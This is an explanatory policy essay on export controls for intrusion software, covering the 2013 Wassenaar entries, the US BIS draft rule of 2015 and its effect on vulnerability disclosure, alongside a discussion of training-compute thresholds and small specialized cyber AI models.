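# Small specialized cyber models, compute thresholds and the lessons of the intrusion-software export controls

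## Security tools, export licences and training compute

A small specialized cyber model is an AI model with up to a few tens of billions of parameters that has been further trained for a narrow security task, such as finding flaws in programs or writing code that exploits them. Many AI rules don't cover such models because they apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Governments had already tried to control offensive software in 2013, when the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that agrees on lists of sensitive goods, added the tools behind commercial spyware to one of those lists and described them by what they do. The description also covered work that defenders do every day, and governments spent years revising it. Both kinds of rule figured in a June 2026 dispute over export controls on models from the American AI company Anthropic.

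### One flaw, two countries

Suppose a security researcher in Chicago examines a home router made by a company in Japan and finds that sending an overlong password to the login page gives the sender full control of the device. This is a vulnerability, a flaw in software that lets someone make it do what its owner did not allow. To confirm it, the researcher writes a few dozen lines of code that send the password and open a command prompt on the router. That code is an exploit, which is code or a method that makes use of a vulnerability. An exploit need not do harm. *Exploits, Malware, and Incidents*, a reference page from the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, includes both code that only demonstrates a flaw and code that helps someone attack a system.

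The researcher could keep quiet, sell the exploit, post it online or tell the manufacturer. The established process for telling the manufacturer is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) sets out step by step. The researcher sends the manufacturer a report, sometimes with the exploit attached as a "proof of concept". The manufacturer confirms the problem, acknowledges the report and says when it expects to release a patch. The researcher may test the patch before release, which in practice means running the exploit again to check that it no longer works. The two sides exchange draft advisories and publish on an agreed day, and the flaw gets a number in a public catalogue. The owners of the routers still have to install the patch after it is released.

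Until that day both sides keep the details private, because a public warning without a fix gives attackers a head start. CERT/CC warns that if one person can find a flaw, somebody else can too, and a leak becomes more likely as more people learn of the flaw and the wait grows longer. Anything that delays the researcher's first email therefore increases the risk that attackers will learn of the flaw before a fix is ready.

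Vulnerability reports routinely cross borders. Microsoft paid $17 million in one year to 344 researchers from 59 countries who had reported flaws in its products (Microsoft, 2025). According to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges*, the company paid more than $20 million the next year for 2,531 reports from 562 researchers in 64 countries, and AI drove a steep rise in reports in the second half of that year.

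Organisations also pay people to attack them. In a penetration test, a team tries to break into a client's systems with the client's agreement and then reports how it got in. *CHECK penetration testing*, from the British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes testers as "using the same tools and techniques as an adversary might". They need to, because a test with weaker tools would show only that the client can withstand weak tools. If a tester and a criminal both have the router exploit, their copies may match byte for byte. The tester has the client's permission and reports the results, but an official cannot learn either fact from the code alone. Such software is a dual-use item, the term for goods, software or know-how with both civilian uses and military or otherwise harmful ones.

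### From a list in Vienna to a licence

Governments control the spread of dual-use items mainly through export licensing, based on lists that several states write together. The Wassenaar Arrangement writes the list for conventional arms and related dual-use goods. It began work in 1996 as the successor to COCOM, a Cold War export-control committee. Its *About Us* page lists 42 members: every EU state except Cyprus, plus Argentina, Australia, Canada, India, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, Norway, Russia, South Africa, South Korea, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and Israel do not belong. Korzak (2025), in *Regulating Commercial Spyware Through Export Controls*, treats the limited membership as a built-in weakness, because a company can escape a licence requirement by moving its offices elsewhere.

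The members' representatives normally hold one decision-making meeting a year, usually in December, and change the lists only by consensus, so any member, including Russia or Ukraine, can block a new entry. The Munitions List covers items specially designed for military use. The dual-use list has nine categories, from special materials to aerospace, with computers in Category 4 and information security in Category 5, Part 2. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) describes the lists of such groups as politically rather than legally binding. An entry has no legal force until a state writes it into its own law, and each state decides alone whether to allow a given shipment.

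The relevant US law is the Export Administration Regulations, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces. Exporters work through a sequence that BIS sets out for the public in seven steps and explains at much greater length in *Part 732*.

The researcher emailing an exploit from Chicago to Japan first asks whether the regulations cover it. They cover nearly everything located in the United States, apart from some fixed exclusions. The researcher then checks the exploit against the US control list, which consists of numbered entries. Each entry is a legal description that determines whether an item needs a licence. Entry 5D002, for example, covers encryption software. The exporter has to work out which entry fits, if any. BIS will classify an item on request, but an exporter who classifies it wrongly still needs the licence. Anything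 that fits no entry goes into a residual class called EAR99 and in many cases needs no licence.

If an entry fits the item, it gives a reason for control, such as national security, and the exporter checks that reason against the destination in a table of countries. An "X" in the box for Japan means that emailing the item there requires a licence. Separate prohibitions depend on who will receive the item and how they will use it, and these apply even to unlisted items. An exporter who needs a licence may still qualify for a licence exception, which is a standing permission to export a controlled item without applying, on stated conditions. Otherwise, the exporter applies to BIS and waits for a decision.

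Under the definitions in BIS's *Part 734*, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A conversation or a look at a screen can count as a release if it reveals the controlled material. The rule covers source code, the text that a programmer writes, but not object code, the compiled form that a machine runs. According to BIS's *Deemed exports FAQs*, the release needs a licence only if sending the same technology to the person's home country would need one. BIS's *Deemed exports* page explains that the rule does not apply to permanent residents or naturalized citizens. If the researcher in Chicago shows the source code to an Indian colleague on a temporary visa, that can therefore require the same permission as sending it to India.

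The most important exclusion for people who write software concerns publication. Unclassified technology or software counts as "published" if it has been made available to the public without restrictions on its further spread, and it then generally falls outside the regulations. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, in the August 2026 text of the online Code of Federal Regulations, lists posting on a public website and unlimited distribution at an open conference among the ways to publish. Some encryption software remains controlled even after publication, as do files that a machine tool or 3D printer can use directly to make a gun. BIS notes that Americans also remain bound by a separate ban on supporting weapons proliferation.

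Under this exclusion, a researcher who posts the router exploit's code where anyone, including attackers, can get it has generally put it outside the regulations. A researcher who follows the disclosure guide and sends the code privately to the manufacturer may need a licence if a control-list entry describes it, because the code is not yet public. The exclusion also covers manuscripts submitted to journal editors or conference organisers with a view to publication, but its examples do not include vendors.

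Wassenaar controls apply to transfers and, as Korzak points out, do not cover the development, production, possession or use of an item. Someone can write an exploit, store it and use it within their own country without an export licence, though using it may break other laws. Transfers are hard to detect when the item is a file. In a 2026 paper on export controls and AI, SIPRI observes that enforcement then depends on special procedures, such as audits that use digital forensics.

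### What training compute measures

Many AI rules depend on how much arithmetic went into making a model. A language model is in effect a very large formula whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. During training, the developer feeds in text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts each next token, and the training program adjusts the parameters in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs).

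A common estimate puts training compute at 6 × parameters × training tokens. The six comes from a simple count. To make a prediction, the computer performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For a general model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text, the sum is:

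6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The estimate leaves out some smaller amounts of computation but is close enough for most regulatory purposes. For a model that uses only part of its network on each token, only the parameters in use are counted. A developer can calculate the estimate before training begins from the planned numbers of parameters and training tokens, which helps explain why lawmakers have used it to set compute thresholds, above which certain rules apply to a model. But the formula doesn't account for the subject of the training text, so two models of the same size get the same estimate if one is trained on fifteen trillion tokens of cookery and the other on fifteen trillion tokens of exploit code.

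A model can also be trained further after its original training run. This is called fine-tuning, and it usually uses a much smaller set of examples chosen for some purpose. Fine-tuning the same 400-billion-parameter model on another 1.5 billion tokens would take about 3.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, one ten-thousandth of the first run, and could noticeably change what the model is good at. Fine-tuning a smaller model would take proportionally less compute.

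When a model has open weights, its developer has published the parameters for anyone to download, run and modify. Outsiders can fine-tune the model on their own hardware, remove its tendency to refuse certain requests and pass the result on, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Weights on a public website also look much like the other published software and technology that the American exclusion covers.

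Export law is less settled on weights that stay private. SIPRI explains that a model may count as software or as technology, and that the answer often depends on whether it was specially designed for a listed item or is required for that item to reach its controlled performance. States interpret these tests differently. A basic learning algorithm will usually not meet them because it has so many uses. SIPRI suggests also looking at the training data, since how a developer selects and labels examples can reveal the model's intended use.

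Most practical security work with a model also involves a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools, selects its input and checks its output. For the router, a scaffold might pass the model the login code one function at a time, prompt it for an input that would break the code, try each suggestion on a test device and return the error messages to the model until an input works. A better scaffold can help the same model find more flaws without adding to its training compute.

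### Counting an input, describing a function

A compute threshold measures an input, so it applies regardless of a model's purpose. A very large translation model can exceed the threshold while a small model fine-tuned to write exploits falls far below it, and the rule then burdens only the first developer. A control-list entry like the 2013 one for intrusion software describes a function instead, so size does not matter. But an exploit does the same thing to a router whoever runs it, and Korzak reports that governments struggled to find a workable definition that would separate the tools defenders need from the tools of surveillance and intrusion. A broad description can cover the email from Chicago to Japan, while a narrow one may let a spyware company redesign its product to avoid the wording and keep selling it.

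## 2011–2013: How intrusion software came under export control

### Spyware sales and the Arab Spring

After the Egyptian government fell in 2011, dissidents found documents in which Gamma International, based in Oxford, had offered Hosni Mubarak's regime a program called FinSpy for €287,000. FinSpy, part of Gamma's FinFisher product family, infected a target's computer or phone through a fake software update or a USB stick. It then let the operator read email, listen to Skype and phone calls, and search files. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Government ramps up controls on FinSpy surveillance software* (2012) also reports that Bloomberg had traced FinFisher malware to attacks on Bahraini activists. Privacy International, a British campaign group, reported it in six more places, including Turkmenistan and Ethiopia.

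The Italian company Hacking Team sold a rival product, Remote Control System. The company's clients became widely known only in July 2015, when intruders published about 400 gigabytes of its data. *Data, Interrupted* (Maurer and Diamond, 2015) reports that the files showed dealings with security agencies in more than 20 countries, including Sudan and Uzbekistan. Amesys, a French company, made a product that monitors traffic on a whole network instead of breaking into one device. The company faced a lawsuit over Libya.

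It was hard to prove that a particular sale had led to a particular arrest. Bromley (2017), in *Export Controls, Human Security and Cyber-surveillance Technology*, notes that many allegations rested on evidence that abusive security services had the systems, without directly linking the systems to the abuse. Police in democracies bought the same products, and by 2015 there were reports of government agencies using such software in Germany, Italy, Poland and Spain, among other countries. Export licensing suited this situation because it lets a government approve a sale to one police force and refuse a sale to another.

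Existing controls covered some of this trade by accident. The Wassenaar list had long included products with strong encryption, and spyware encrypts the data it sends back to its operator. In September 2012 British officials told Privacy International that FinSpy needed a licence for sales outside Europe "because it is designed to use controlled cryptography". The same requirement would have applied to a harmless product with the same encryption, and Gamma could have avoided it by changing how FinSpy encrypted its data.

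Foreign Secretary William Hague committed Britain to seeking a specific list of controlled items through the Wassenaar Arrangement, as Privacy International reported in *British government welcomes Foreign Affairs Committee recommendation to control exports*. Britain wanted an international rule because several countries supplied these products and many of the firms worked from more than one country, according to the UK government's *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2013* (2014). British officials opened the discussion in 2012 and submitted formal proposals in 2013. Britain called its target "Advanced Persistent Threat Software and related equipment (offensive cyber tools)", according to Privacy International's *International Agreement Reached Controlling Export Of Mass And Intrusive Surveillance Technology*. France submitted a separate proposal on network surveillance.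 Both governments had faced criticism for letting surveillance products go to authoritarian states.

All 41 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement at the time agreed to the additions in December 2013. The Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2013) lists a new definition of intrusion software, three new entries that rely on it, and entry 5.A.1.j for network surveillance. The European Union applied them from the start of 2015.

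Campaigners had pushed for the controls on human-rights grounds, but the official justification was security. According to Bromley, the stated reason in the proposal on intrusion software was that such tools "may be detrimental to international and regional security and stability". The Arrangement has no clear mandate to list items for human-rights reasons alone, and some members would probably have objected to doing so.

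The two proposals produced very different texts. The French entry covers only equipment that can do all of the following on a network the size of a national backbone: analyse and extract the content of messages, index what it extracts, search it by personal characteristics, and map the relationships of a person or group. Privacy International thought this so narrow that it might miss some of the systems that worried campaigners most, but it warned within days of the agreement that the definitions in the British text were too broad.

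Both sides of the argument that followed looked back to the encryption controls of the 1990s. The United States then treated strong encryption as a munition, and from 1993 to 1996 the FBI investigated Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP, for exporting it without a licence. In 1998 the Wassenaar members added strong encryption to their list, with strength measured by key length. Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019) recount in *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* that in 2000 the EU ended the controls on trade between its own members, and the Clinton administration relaxed American controls on exports to EU members and some other countries. The security researchers Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014) saw this history as a warning in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software ... Put Security Research and Defense At Risk*. They suggested that the internet's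 main protocols had matured without encryption at their core because working on it had been legally risky. In *Considerations on Wassenaar Arrangement Control List Additions for Surveillance Technologies*, a 2015 defence of the new entries, Anderson agreed that this history explained the researchers' fears. He replied that the new control on intrusion software did not depend on encryption and that its drafters had taken some care to limit it.

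### What counts as intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2015) keeps the 2013 wording, under which software has to meet two conditions to count as intrusion software.

Under the first, someone must have "specially designed or modified" the software so that it hides from monitoring tools or gets past protective countermeasures. Monitoring tools include antivirus products, firewalls and systems that watch for intruders. Protective countermeasures are techniques "designed to ensure the safe execution of code", and the list gives three examples. Data Execution Prevention stops a processor from running instructions out of memory meant for data. Address Space Layout Randomisation (ASLR) loads the parts of a program at unpredictable addresses, so an attacker can't know in advance where they are. Sandboxing confines a program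 to a limited part of the system.

To meet the second condition, the software must do at least one of three things: extract data from a computer or other network-capable device, modify system or user data, or change the "standard execution path" of a program so that the program runs instructions supplied from outside.

The exploit for the Japanese router meets the second condition, because the overlong password spills into memory that the login program relies on and makes it run the researcher's commands. If the router uses ASLR and the exploit gets around it, the exploit also meets the first condition and is intrusion software. If the manufacturer built in no such protection, the exploit falls outside the definition unless it hides from a monitoring tool, even though it gives the attacker the same full control. The login page doesn't count as a countermeasure, because it checks who the user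 is and does nothing to make code run safely.

Neither condition refers to harm, the buyer or the device owner's consent. The UK government described intrusion software to Parliament as software "designed to be covertly installed on a computer or smartphone". Requiring covert installation would have been a useful limit, since a penetration tester works with the client's agreement, but the adopted definition does not include that requirement.

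The list exempts several kinds of product by name, including reverse engineering tools, debuggers, which programmers use to pause a running program and inspect it, and hypervisors, which run several virtual computers on one machine. It also exempts digital rights management software, which enforces copyright restrictions, and software that manufacturers, administrators or users install to track or recover a device. Several of these could otherwise be controlled, because a debugger alters a program's execution path and tracking software extracts data. The list does not exempt penetration testing, security patching or reporting a flaw.

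Two general notes at the front of the list contain further exemptions. Under the General Software Note, software needs no licence if it is in the public domain, or if anyone can buy it from stock without restriction and install it without substantial help from the supplier. The General Technology Note exempts know-how that is in the public domain, is part of basic scientific research, or is needed for a patent application.

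### Leaving the exploit alone and controlling its tools

Software does not need a licence simply because it meets the definition of intrusion software. The drafters used the term only to specify what the controls cover, which is things that have a stated relationship to intrusion software. According to Privacy International's *Export controls and the implications for security research tools*, which draws on a discussion with experts involved in the drafting, directly controlling malware would have stopped researchers and antivirus companies from sharing samples.

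| Entry | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 4.A.5 | Systems, equipment and components specially designed or modified to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software |
| 4.D.4 | Software specially designed or modified for the same purposes |
| 4.D.1.a | Software specially designed or modified to develop or produce anything in the two entries above |
| 4.E.1.a | Technology for developing, producing or using anything in those entries |
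| 4.E.1.c | Technology for developing intrusion software itself |

Entries 4.D.1.a and 4.E.1.a were older and apply to a whole category of the list, so they extended to the new items automatically. "Technology" here means know-how, including technical documents and assistance.

The arrangement makes some sense for a product like FinFisher. The program on a victim's phone is easy to copy but of little use by itself. A government customer also needs software to configure it, a way to get it onto the phone and servers to collect what it sends back. One Gamma product, FinFly ISP, was plainly equipment for delivering intrusion software. It was installed at an internet provider and inserted FinSpy into ordinary files as people downloaded them. Anderson reports that in Turkmenistan it gave the authorities access to all international internet traffic.

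Entry 4.E.1.c departs from this design because it controls the know-how for making intrusion software, even though the drafters had decided not to control the software itself.

### Four items under the 2013 text

The controls cover FinSpy's commercial spyware console, as the drafters intended. The console lists infected devices, displays the data they send and helps the operator create new copies of the spyware. The spyware counts as intrusion software because it evades antivirus products and extracts data, and entry 4.D.4 applies to the console because it generates, operates and communicates with that software. The General Software Note does not exempt the console, since Gamma sold only to governments, provided extensive support and charged at least €1,170 per target. But Anderson concludes that the note did exempt BlackShades, a spying program that anyone could buy for $40 with unlimited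 use, even though agents linked to governments had used it against dissidents.

A penetration-testing framework performs many of the same functions. Metasploit, the best known, lets a tester choose an exploit from a library, send it to a target machine and then control that machine. Many of those exploits defeat protective countermeasures, so Metasploit delivers and communicates with intrusion software and appears to match 4.D.4. Anderson puts it outside the control because the public can freely obtain it, but that argument covers only the open-source version. If a company sold a similar framework only to vetted security firms, to keep it away from criminals, and sent engineers to help install it, the product would lose the exemption because the sale would be restricted and the support substantial. The company could avoid the licence requirement by selling to everybody. Anderson recognises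 that vendors may restrict access to prevent misuse, and sensibly proposes that officials tell the two kinds of product apart by whether they have a legitimate use in strengthening security, but the entry contains no such test.

A technical report on a new exploit can be controlled under 4.E.1.c if it counts as technology for the "development" of intrusion software. The list defines development as all stages before serial production, including design research, design analyses and the testing of prototypes. A report that only names the faulty function in the router's login program probably doesn't meet this definition. But manufacturers often need more detail to judge how serious a flaw is, and a report that explains how to get around ASLR and make the router run outside commands is a set of instructions for building the exploit. Publishing the report would exempt it from control, as under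 the American exclusion, but emailing it privately to Japan would not. It would also be hard to exempt the report as basic scientific research, because it has a practical purpose. The explanation of how the exploit works may therefore need a licence, even though the exploit attached to the same email does not, because it is intrusion software.

The last item is an ordinary program that patches another in memory. Administrators use this technique, known as hot-patching, to repair servers that have to run day and night without restarting them. The patching program searches the server's memory for the faulty function, whose address ASLR has randomised, and overwrites the beginning of it with a jump to corrected code. Bratus and colleagues argue that the search defeats ASLR, because it reveals the address that ASLR conceals, and that a judge who knew the technology would agree. The jump changes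 the execution path so that the server runs instructions from outside. On that reading, a security patch is intrusion software, and the program that generates or delivers it falls under 4.D.4. The exclusion for software that administrators install doesn't cover hot-patching, because it is limited to tracking and recovering devices.

The outcome depends on whether an official looks at the whole product or at its search component, and the list doesn't settle which. The program's makers designed it to repair servers, so finding the address could be called incidental. But they designed the search component specifically to find what ASLR had moved.

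### Techniques and products

Bratus and colleagues argued that such cases arise because the definition treats elementary techniques, which they compared to a carpenter's saws and hammers, as signs of bad intent. One of their examples is Detours, a Microsoft library that intercepts a running program's functions by rewriting them in memory. Developers use it to patch, monitor and debug software, and malware authors use it too. Detours also comes with utilities that attach new code to existing programs, so Bratus and colleagues counted it both as intrusion software and as a tool that the entries control.

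They argued that the named exclusions can't fix this, because the exclusions apply to finished products while the definition applies to the components inside them. A debugger is exempt, but it contains a module that diverts the program under inspection. A researcher may well write and share that module separately, and without a full debugger's windows and menus, it might not qualify for the exemption. Much of the field's progress comes from work on such components.

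They also thought the two-layer design controlled the wrong layer. Programmers advance by moving work out of individual programs and into libraries, compilers and other tools that automate it. The list does not cover an exploit that a researcher writes by hand, but a program that produces exploits counts as a tool for generating intrusion software. Academic groups were building such programs in 2014 for defensive reasons. Large programs contain more bugs than anyone can fix at once, and a working exploit proves that a particular bug is dangerous and should be fixed first. The entries would have covered this work once it moved from a university prototype to a company's product.

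Some of their claims go too far. They note that Firefox had more than ten thousand add-ons, each of which changes what the browser executes, and conclude that the idea of a standard execution path makes little sense for modern software. But an ordinary add-on uses an interface that the browser's makers provide and doesn't need to evade antivirus software or defeat a countermeasure, so it fails the first condition. Their statement that all innovative software is intrusion software in the long run also goes too far. Their case is much stronger for security tools, which routinely have to get past protections to test or repair a system.

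They proposed controlling "exfiltration software" instead, meaning software designed to transmit data that it did not create, without the informed permission of the data's creator or of a user or administrator. This would bring back consent, which the 2013 definition lacks. It would also be easier to check, since an examiner can see whether a program asks for permission before it sends a file. The proposed definition would exclude hot-patching and most exploits. It would also exclude a tool that only plants false evidence on a dissident's laptop or destroys its files, although the 2013 wording covers such tools because it includes the modification of data.

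### What the drafters intended

The negotiators told the website Just Security that critics had misread their aim. They said they wanted to curb the trade in surveillance systems such as FinFisher, and had no wish to control the exploits and rootkits (malware that hides deep inside a system) that researchers often use for legitimate purposes. The experts who spoke to Privacy International said that vulnerability reports were not a target either. The group found this credible, partly because Britain was spending £860 million over five years to promote its own cybersecurity industry and was unlikely to burden it deliberately.

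The text leaves the exploit itself uncontrolled, as the drafters intended, because no entry requires a licence for intrusion software as such. But readers sympathetic to the controls reached that result by different routes. Maurer and Diamond treat exploits for undisclosed flaws as intrusion software, which the list leaves uncontrolled, while Anderson holds that a standalone exploit is not intrusion software. The difference matters for the technical report, because if Maurer and Diamond are right, know-how for writing an exploit is technology for developing intrusion software, and 4.E.1.c applies to it. Anderson's reading would leave the report uncontrolled, but it is hard to square with a definition whose last clause describes what many exploits do. He conceded that the definition resembled the code researchers write to demonstrate a flaw, and he urged officials to "refrain from considering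 broad interpretations", which implies that the wording allowed them.

Anderson also argued that the technology control covered only development, so training and support after a sale would escape it. But 4.E.1.a also covers technology for the use of a controlled console. The General Technology Note exempts only the minimum technology a customer needs to install, run and maintain a product whose export a government has already approved.

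The drafters' assurance about penetration-testing products rested almost entirely on the words "specially designed". Officials could say that a tool merely useful for intrusion was not specially designed for it. But Privacy International found that most countries had no definition of the phrase and that it had already confused exporters and governments. Just Security doubted that anyone could make this distinction in practice. A security auditor's rootkit needs code to install it and code to communicate with it, and it is unclear whether that code is a separate, controlled item or part of the rootkit.

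Ruohonen and Kimppa note that the members adopted the amendment in December 2013 without extensive public discussion, so few outsiders could raise such questions beforehand. The assurances came afterwards, in conversations with campaigners and lawyers, and did not bind the officials who had to write the entries into national law. According to the law firm Steptoe's summary, BIS took the entries in its draft rule of May 2015 to include penetration-testing products and "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers".

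## 2014–2016: The American draft rule and its effect on researchers

BIS normally turns changes to the Wassenaar list into American law by publishing a final rule. But while drafting the rule for the intrusion-software entries, the Commerce Department began to worry that the entries, above all the one on technology, reached much further than it had understood in 2013. It therefore published a proposal and asked for comments, which Kevin Wolf, then the assistant secretary of commerce in charge of export controls, called an "unprecedented step" (Wolf 2016, *Statement of Kevin J. Wolf*).

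Ann Ganzer of the State Department, who headed the US delegation, told a congressional hearing in January 2016 that the American negotiators had meant to control only purpose-built packages that let an operator take data from a system, or manipulate it, without the owner's knowledge. According to the hearing transcript, *Wassenaar* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2017), the Commerce Department had shown the original idea to advisory committees of industry volunteers, who didn't object. Cheri McGuire of the security company Symantec replied that, as far as she knew, nobody from the cybersecurity industry sat on those committees. She also understood that the wording they saw differed from what Wassenaar adopted.

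### What the draft required

BIS published the draft in the Federal Register as *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* on 20 May 2015 and accepted comments until 20 July. The draft repeated the 2013 definition of intrusion software and kept the Wassenaar entries under nearly identical numbers (4.D.4 became 4D004, and 4.E.1.c became 4E001.c). Exporters would have needed a licence to send any listed item anywhere except Canada.

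BIS's draft would also have removed almost all licence exceptions, keeping only one for certain exports to the US government or on its behalf. Many penetration-testing products contain encryption and had qualified for a broad exception for encryption items, which they would have lost. BIS expected to make up for this by issuing broad licences for some types of customer and destination, but the draft did not specify which.

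The draft also removed the exemption for mass-market software, which anyone can buy, so a commercial testing tool would have needed a licence however widely the company sold it. Free tools such as the open-source version of Metasploit still counted as published, so they would not have needed one.

BIS would have looked favourably on exports to American companies and their subsidiaries outside certain countries of concern, to commercial partners in a group of friendly countries, and to the governments of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. To qualify as a commercial partner, a foreign firm needed a contract with the American company and a business reason to receive its proprietary information. BIS would have judged other applications case by case, weighing human rights among other factors.

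These policies did not help with items that "have or support rootkit or zero-day exploit capabilities", for which the draft set a policy of "presumptive denial". The draft defined neither "rootkit" nor "zero-day exploit". The law firm Wiley Rein, in *Commerce Department Proposes Expansive New Rule on Cybersecurity Items* (2015), described a zero-day exploit as one that uses a flaw before the vendor knows about it, and a rootkit as a tool that hides programs and gives its user privileged access to a computer. Defenders work with both. McGuire (2016), in *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, pointed out that most of the flaws penetration testers discover are zero-days, and that Symantec's own security products hook into the operating system much as a rootkit does.

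BIS did not expect many licence applications. Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015) reports that the bureau's initial review had found only a handful of products in the spyware category and five or six network surveillance systems. But in the draft itself, BIS called the rule's impact unknown and asked companies how many more licences they would need and whether the rule would harm legitimate vulnerability research.

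### The FAQ of June 2015

Researchers were most alarmed that the draft counted "proprietary research" on vulnerabilities as controlled technology, which many took to mean they would need a licence to report a flaw. Randy Wheeler, the BIS official responsible for information technology controls, tried to reassure them on a public conference call. The digital-rights group EFF (2015) reported that Wheeler agreed vulnerability research was not controlled, but added that the rule would cover software used to help develop zero-day exploits for sale. EFF objected that researchers use the same software to write academic demonstrations, and that the only difference is whether the result is for sale.

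In June BIS published answers to frequently asked questions about the draft, many of which Bratus (2015) quotes in a public comment. BIS said nobody would need a licence to send exploits, malware samples or proof-of-concept code abroad. Nor would they need one for information on how to find a flaw, what causes it and how to test it. But the rule would cover unpublished information "required for" developing intrusion software, such as technical data for an exploit that can "reliably and predictably defeat protective countermeasures".

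One answer should have helped researchers. Technical data fell outside the regulations, even before publication, if a researcher sent it to a manufacturer or an antivirus company on the understanding that it would become public. This covered much ordinary coordinated disclosure, but not details that the two sides meant to keep private.

Bratus argued that BIS was trying to separate knowledge of a flaw from knowledge of how to exploit it, when the two are the same. An expert can learn how to exploit an unknown flaw from a detailed account of its cause, which BIS did not intend to control. Manufacturers care most about flaws that an attacker can exploit reliably despite protections such as address randomisation, since those protections already deal with many others. BIS therefore wanted to control the information that manufacturers most needed.

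BIS's answers on zero-days added to the confusion. It wrote that a zero-day exploit would not itself need a licence, and that the policy of denial applied to products that contained or delivered such exploits, which it presumed to be "offensive by design". But the draft applied the policy to all the new entries, including 4E001.c, so an official could have treated a private explanation of an unfixed flaw as an item that supports a zero-day capability. Bratus also objected that whether an exploit is a zero-day depends on who knows about the flaw, which can't be determined from the code. Under Wiley Rein's definition, an exploit stops being a zero-day once the vendor learns of the flaw, even though the code is unchanged.

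BIS also wrote that the rule would not cover know-how for malware designed to damage or destroy systems. This seems inconsistent with the definition of intrusion software, which includes the modification of data. It also meant a researcher might need a licence to explain a flaw privately to a manufacturer, while someone giving technical help with a disk-wiping program might not.

Critics thought the FAQ had made matters worse partly because it ruled out some lenient readings of the draft. BIS confirmed that there was no exception for transfers within a company or for deemed exports. It also confirmed that security professionals would need a licence to share criminals' exploit kits with colleagues abroad if the kits were specially designed to generate intrusion software. Bratus replied that a kit may be little more than a collection of exploits with some simple scripts, so the kit could need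 a licence even if none of its exploits did.

### One disclosure under the draft

The table below shows the results that the draft and the FAQ would have produced for the researcher in Chicago with an exploit for a Japanese router. The explanation in the table is a technical account of how to build an exploit that gets around the router's protections.

| Transfer | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| Exploit sample sent to a colleague in India or to the manufacturer in Japan | No |
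| Explanation sent to the manufacturer for later publication | No |
| Explanation sent to the manufacturer or the colleague in India, to stay private | Yes |
| Explanation shown to an Indian colleague in Chicago on a temporary visa, to stay private | Yes |
| Commercial tool for launching exploits, sent to a company's own office in Japan | Yes |

If the researcher sent only the exploit, the manufacturer would have to figure out how it worked. Bratus warned that a manufacturer without the explanation often issues a patch that stops that exploit but leaves the underlying flaw in place. Some manufacturers had first rated a flaw as minor and raised the rating to critical only after several exchanges with the researcher who found it.

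The requirement would have most affected disclosures that had to stay private. Operators of power stations and factories may be unable to patch their control systems quickly, so neither they nor the manufacturer want the details published. A researcher reporting such a flaw could not have promised to publish it, and so would have needed a licence to explain it. An independent researcher with no contract would also have been outside the favourable policy for commercial partners, and the flaw would by definition have been a zero-day.

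Companies would have faced delays in testing their own networks. Iván Arce, a co-founder of the security company Core Security, gave Bratus the example of an administrator at an American company's foreign subsidiary who wants to check 3,000 devices for a newly disclosed flaw. Headquarters has Canvas, a commercial testing tool, and an exploit for the flaw. It could apply for a licence to send the tool abroad, which Arce expected to take between a few days and several weeks. It could instead run the test from the United States, but it would probably have to loosen some of the subsidiary's defences to let the traffic in, and it might still need a licence. The favourable policy for American subsidiaries would have improved the chances of approval, but the company would still have had to apply and wait.

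Attackers can move much faster than that. When the Heartbleed flaw in widely used encryption software became public in April 2014, Symantec saw a surge of attacks within four hours. Discussing details that were already public would not have required a licence, but the episode shows how little time defenders have if a flaw leaks while they are waiting for permission to talk about it.

*Testimony for the Record* (Mulholland, 2016) describes how an actual flaw was disclosed to the software company VMware, where Mulholland led product security. The researcher was in Poland and his parent company in the Netherlands. VMware managed its response from the United States and Canada, a team in India wrote the patch, and several of the engineers in the United States were foreign nationals. According to Mulholland, the draft rule would have required a licence for nearly every link in this chain. He predicted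 delays of "many days if not weeks" and thought the researcher would probably not have reported the flaw.

His count is too high. At the hearing he included a licence from the United States to Canada, which the draft exempted, and one from Poland to the Netherlands, although all but the most sensitive dual-use items move freely within the EU. He also stressed the exploit code, which BIS had said would not need a licence. The Polish researcher reported the flaw in the year before the testimony, even though EU members were already applying the 2013 text. The example is stronger on what would happen after the report arrived, because VMware's American staff would have had to consider whether they needed a licence before discussing the unpublished details with the team in India.

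### What the comments predicted

The Federal Register lists 264 comments on the draft. Wolf described virtually all of them as negative, although some praised the aim and proposed narrower definitions or new licence exceptions. Many commenters argued that the definition covered defensive products. Programs that clean an infected computer, for instance, must interact with the malware to regain control of the machine. Others expected licence applications to delay authorised penetration tests, or feared that the control on technology would cut them off from the independent researchers abroad who find many of the flaws.

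Bratus described several other products that regulators had probably not considered. Security companies run captured malware in an isolated environment and communicate with it to see what it does, so a program built to do this appears to match 4D004. Cisco had released a tool that used a flaw in the TeslaCrypt ransomware to recover victims' files. Bratus argued that the tool itself met the definition of intrusion software, so software for delivering it to victims could need a licence. He also pointed to paid training courses at security conferences, whose materials are often unpublished and whose students come from many countries.

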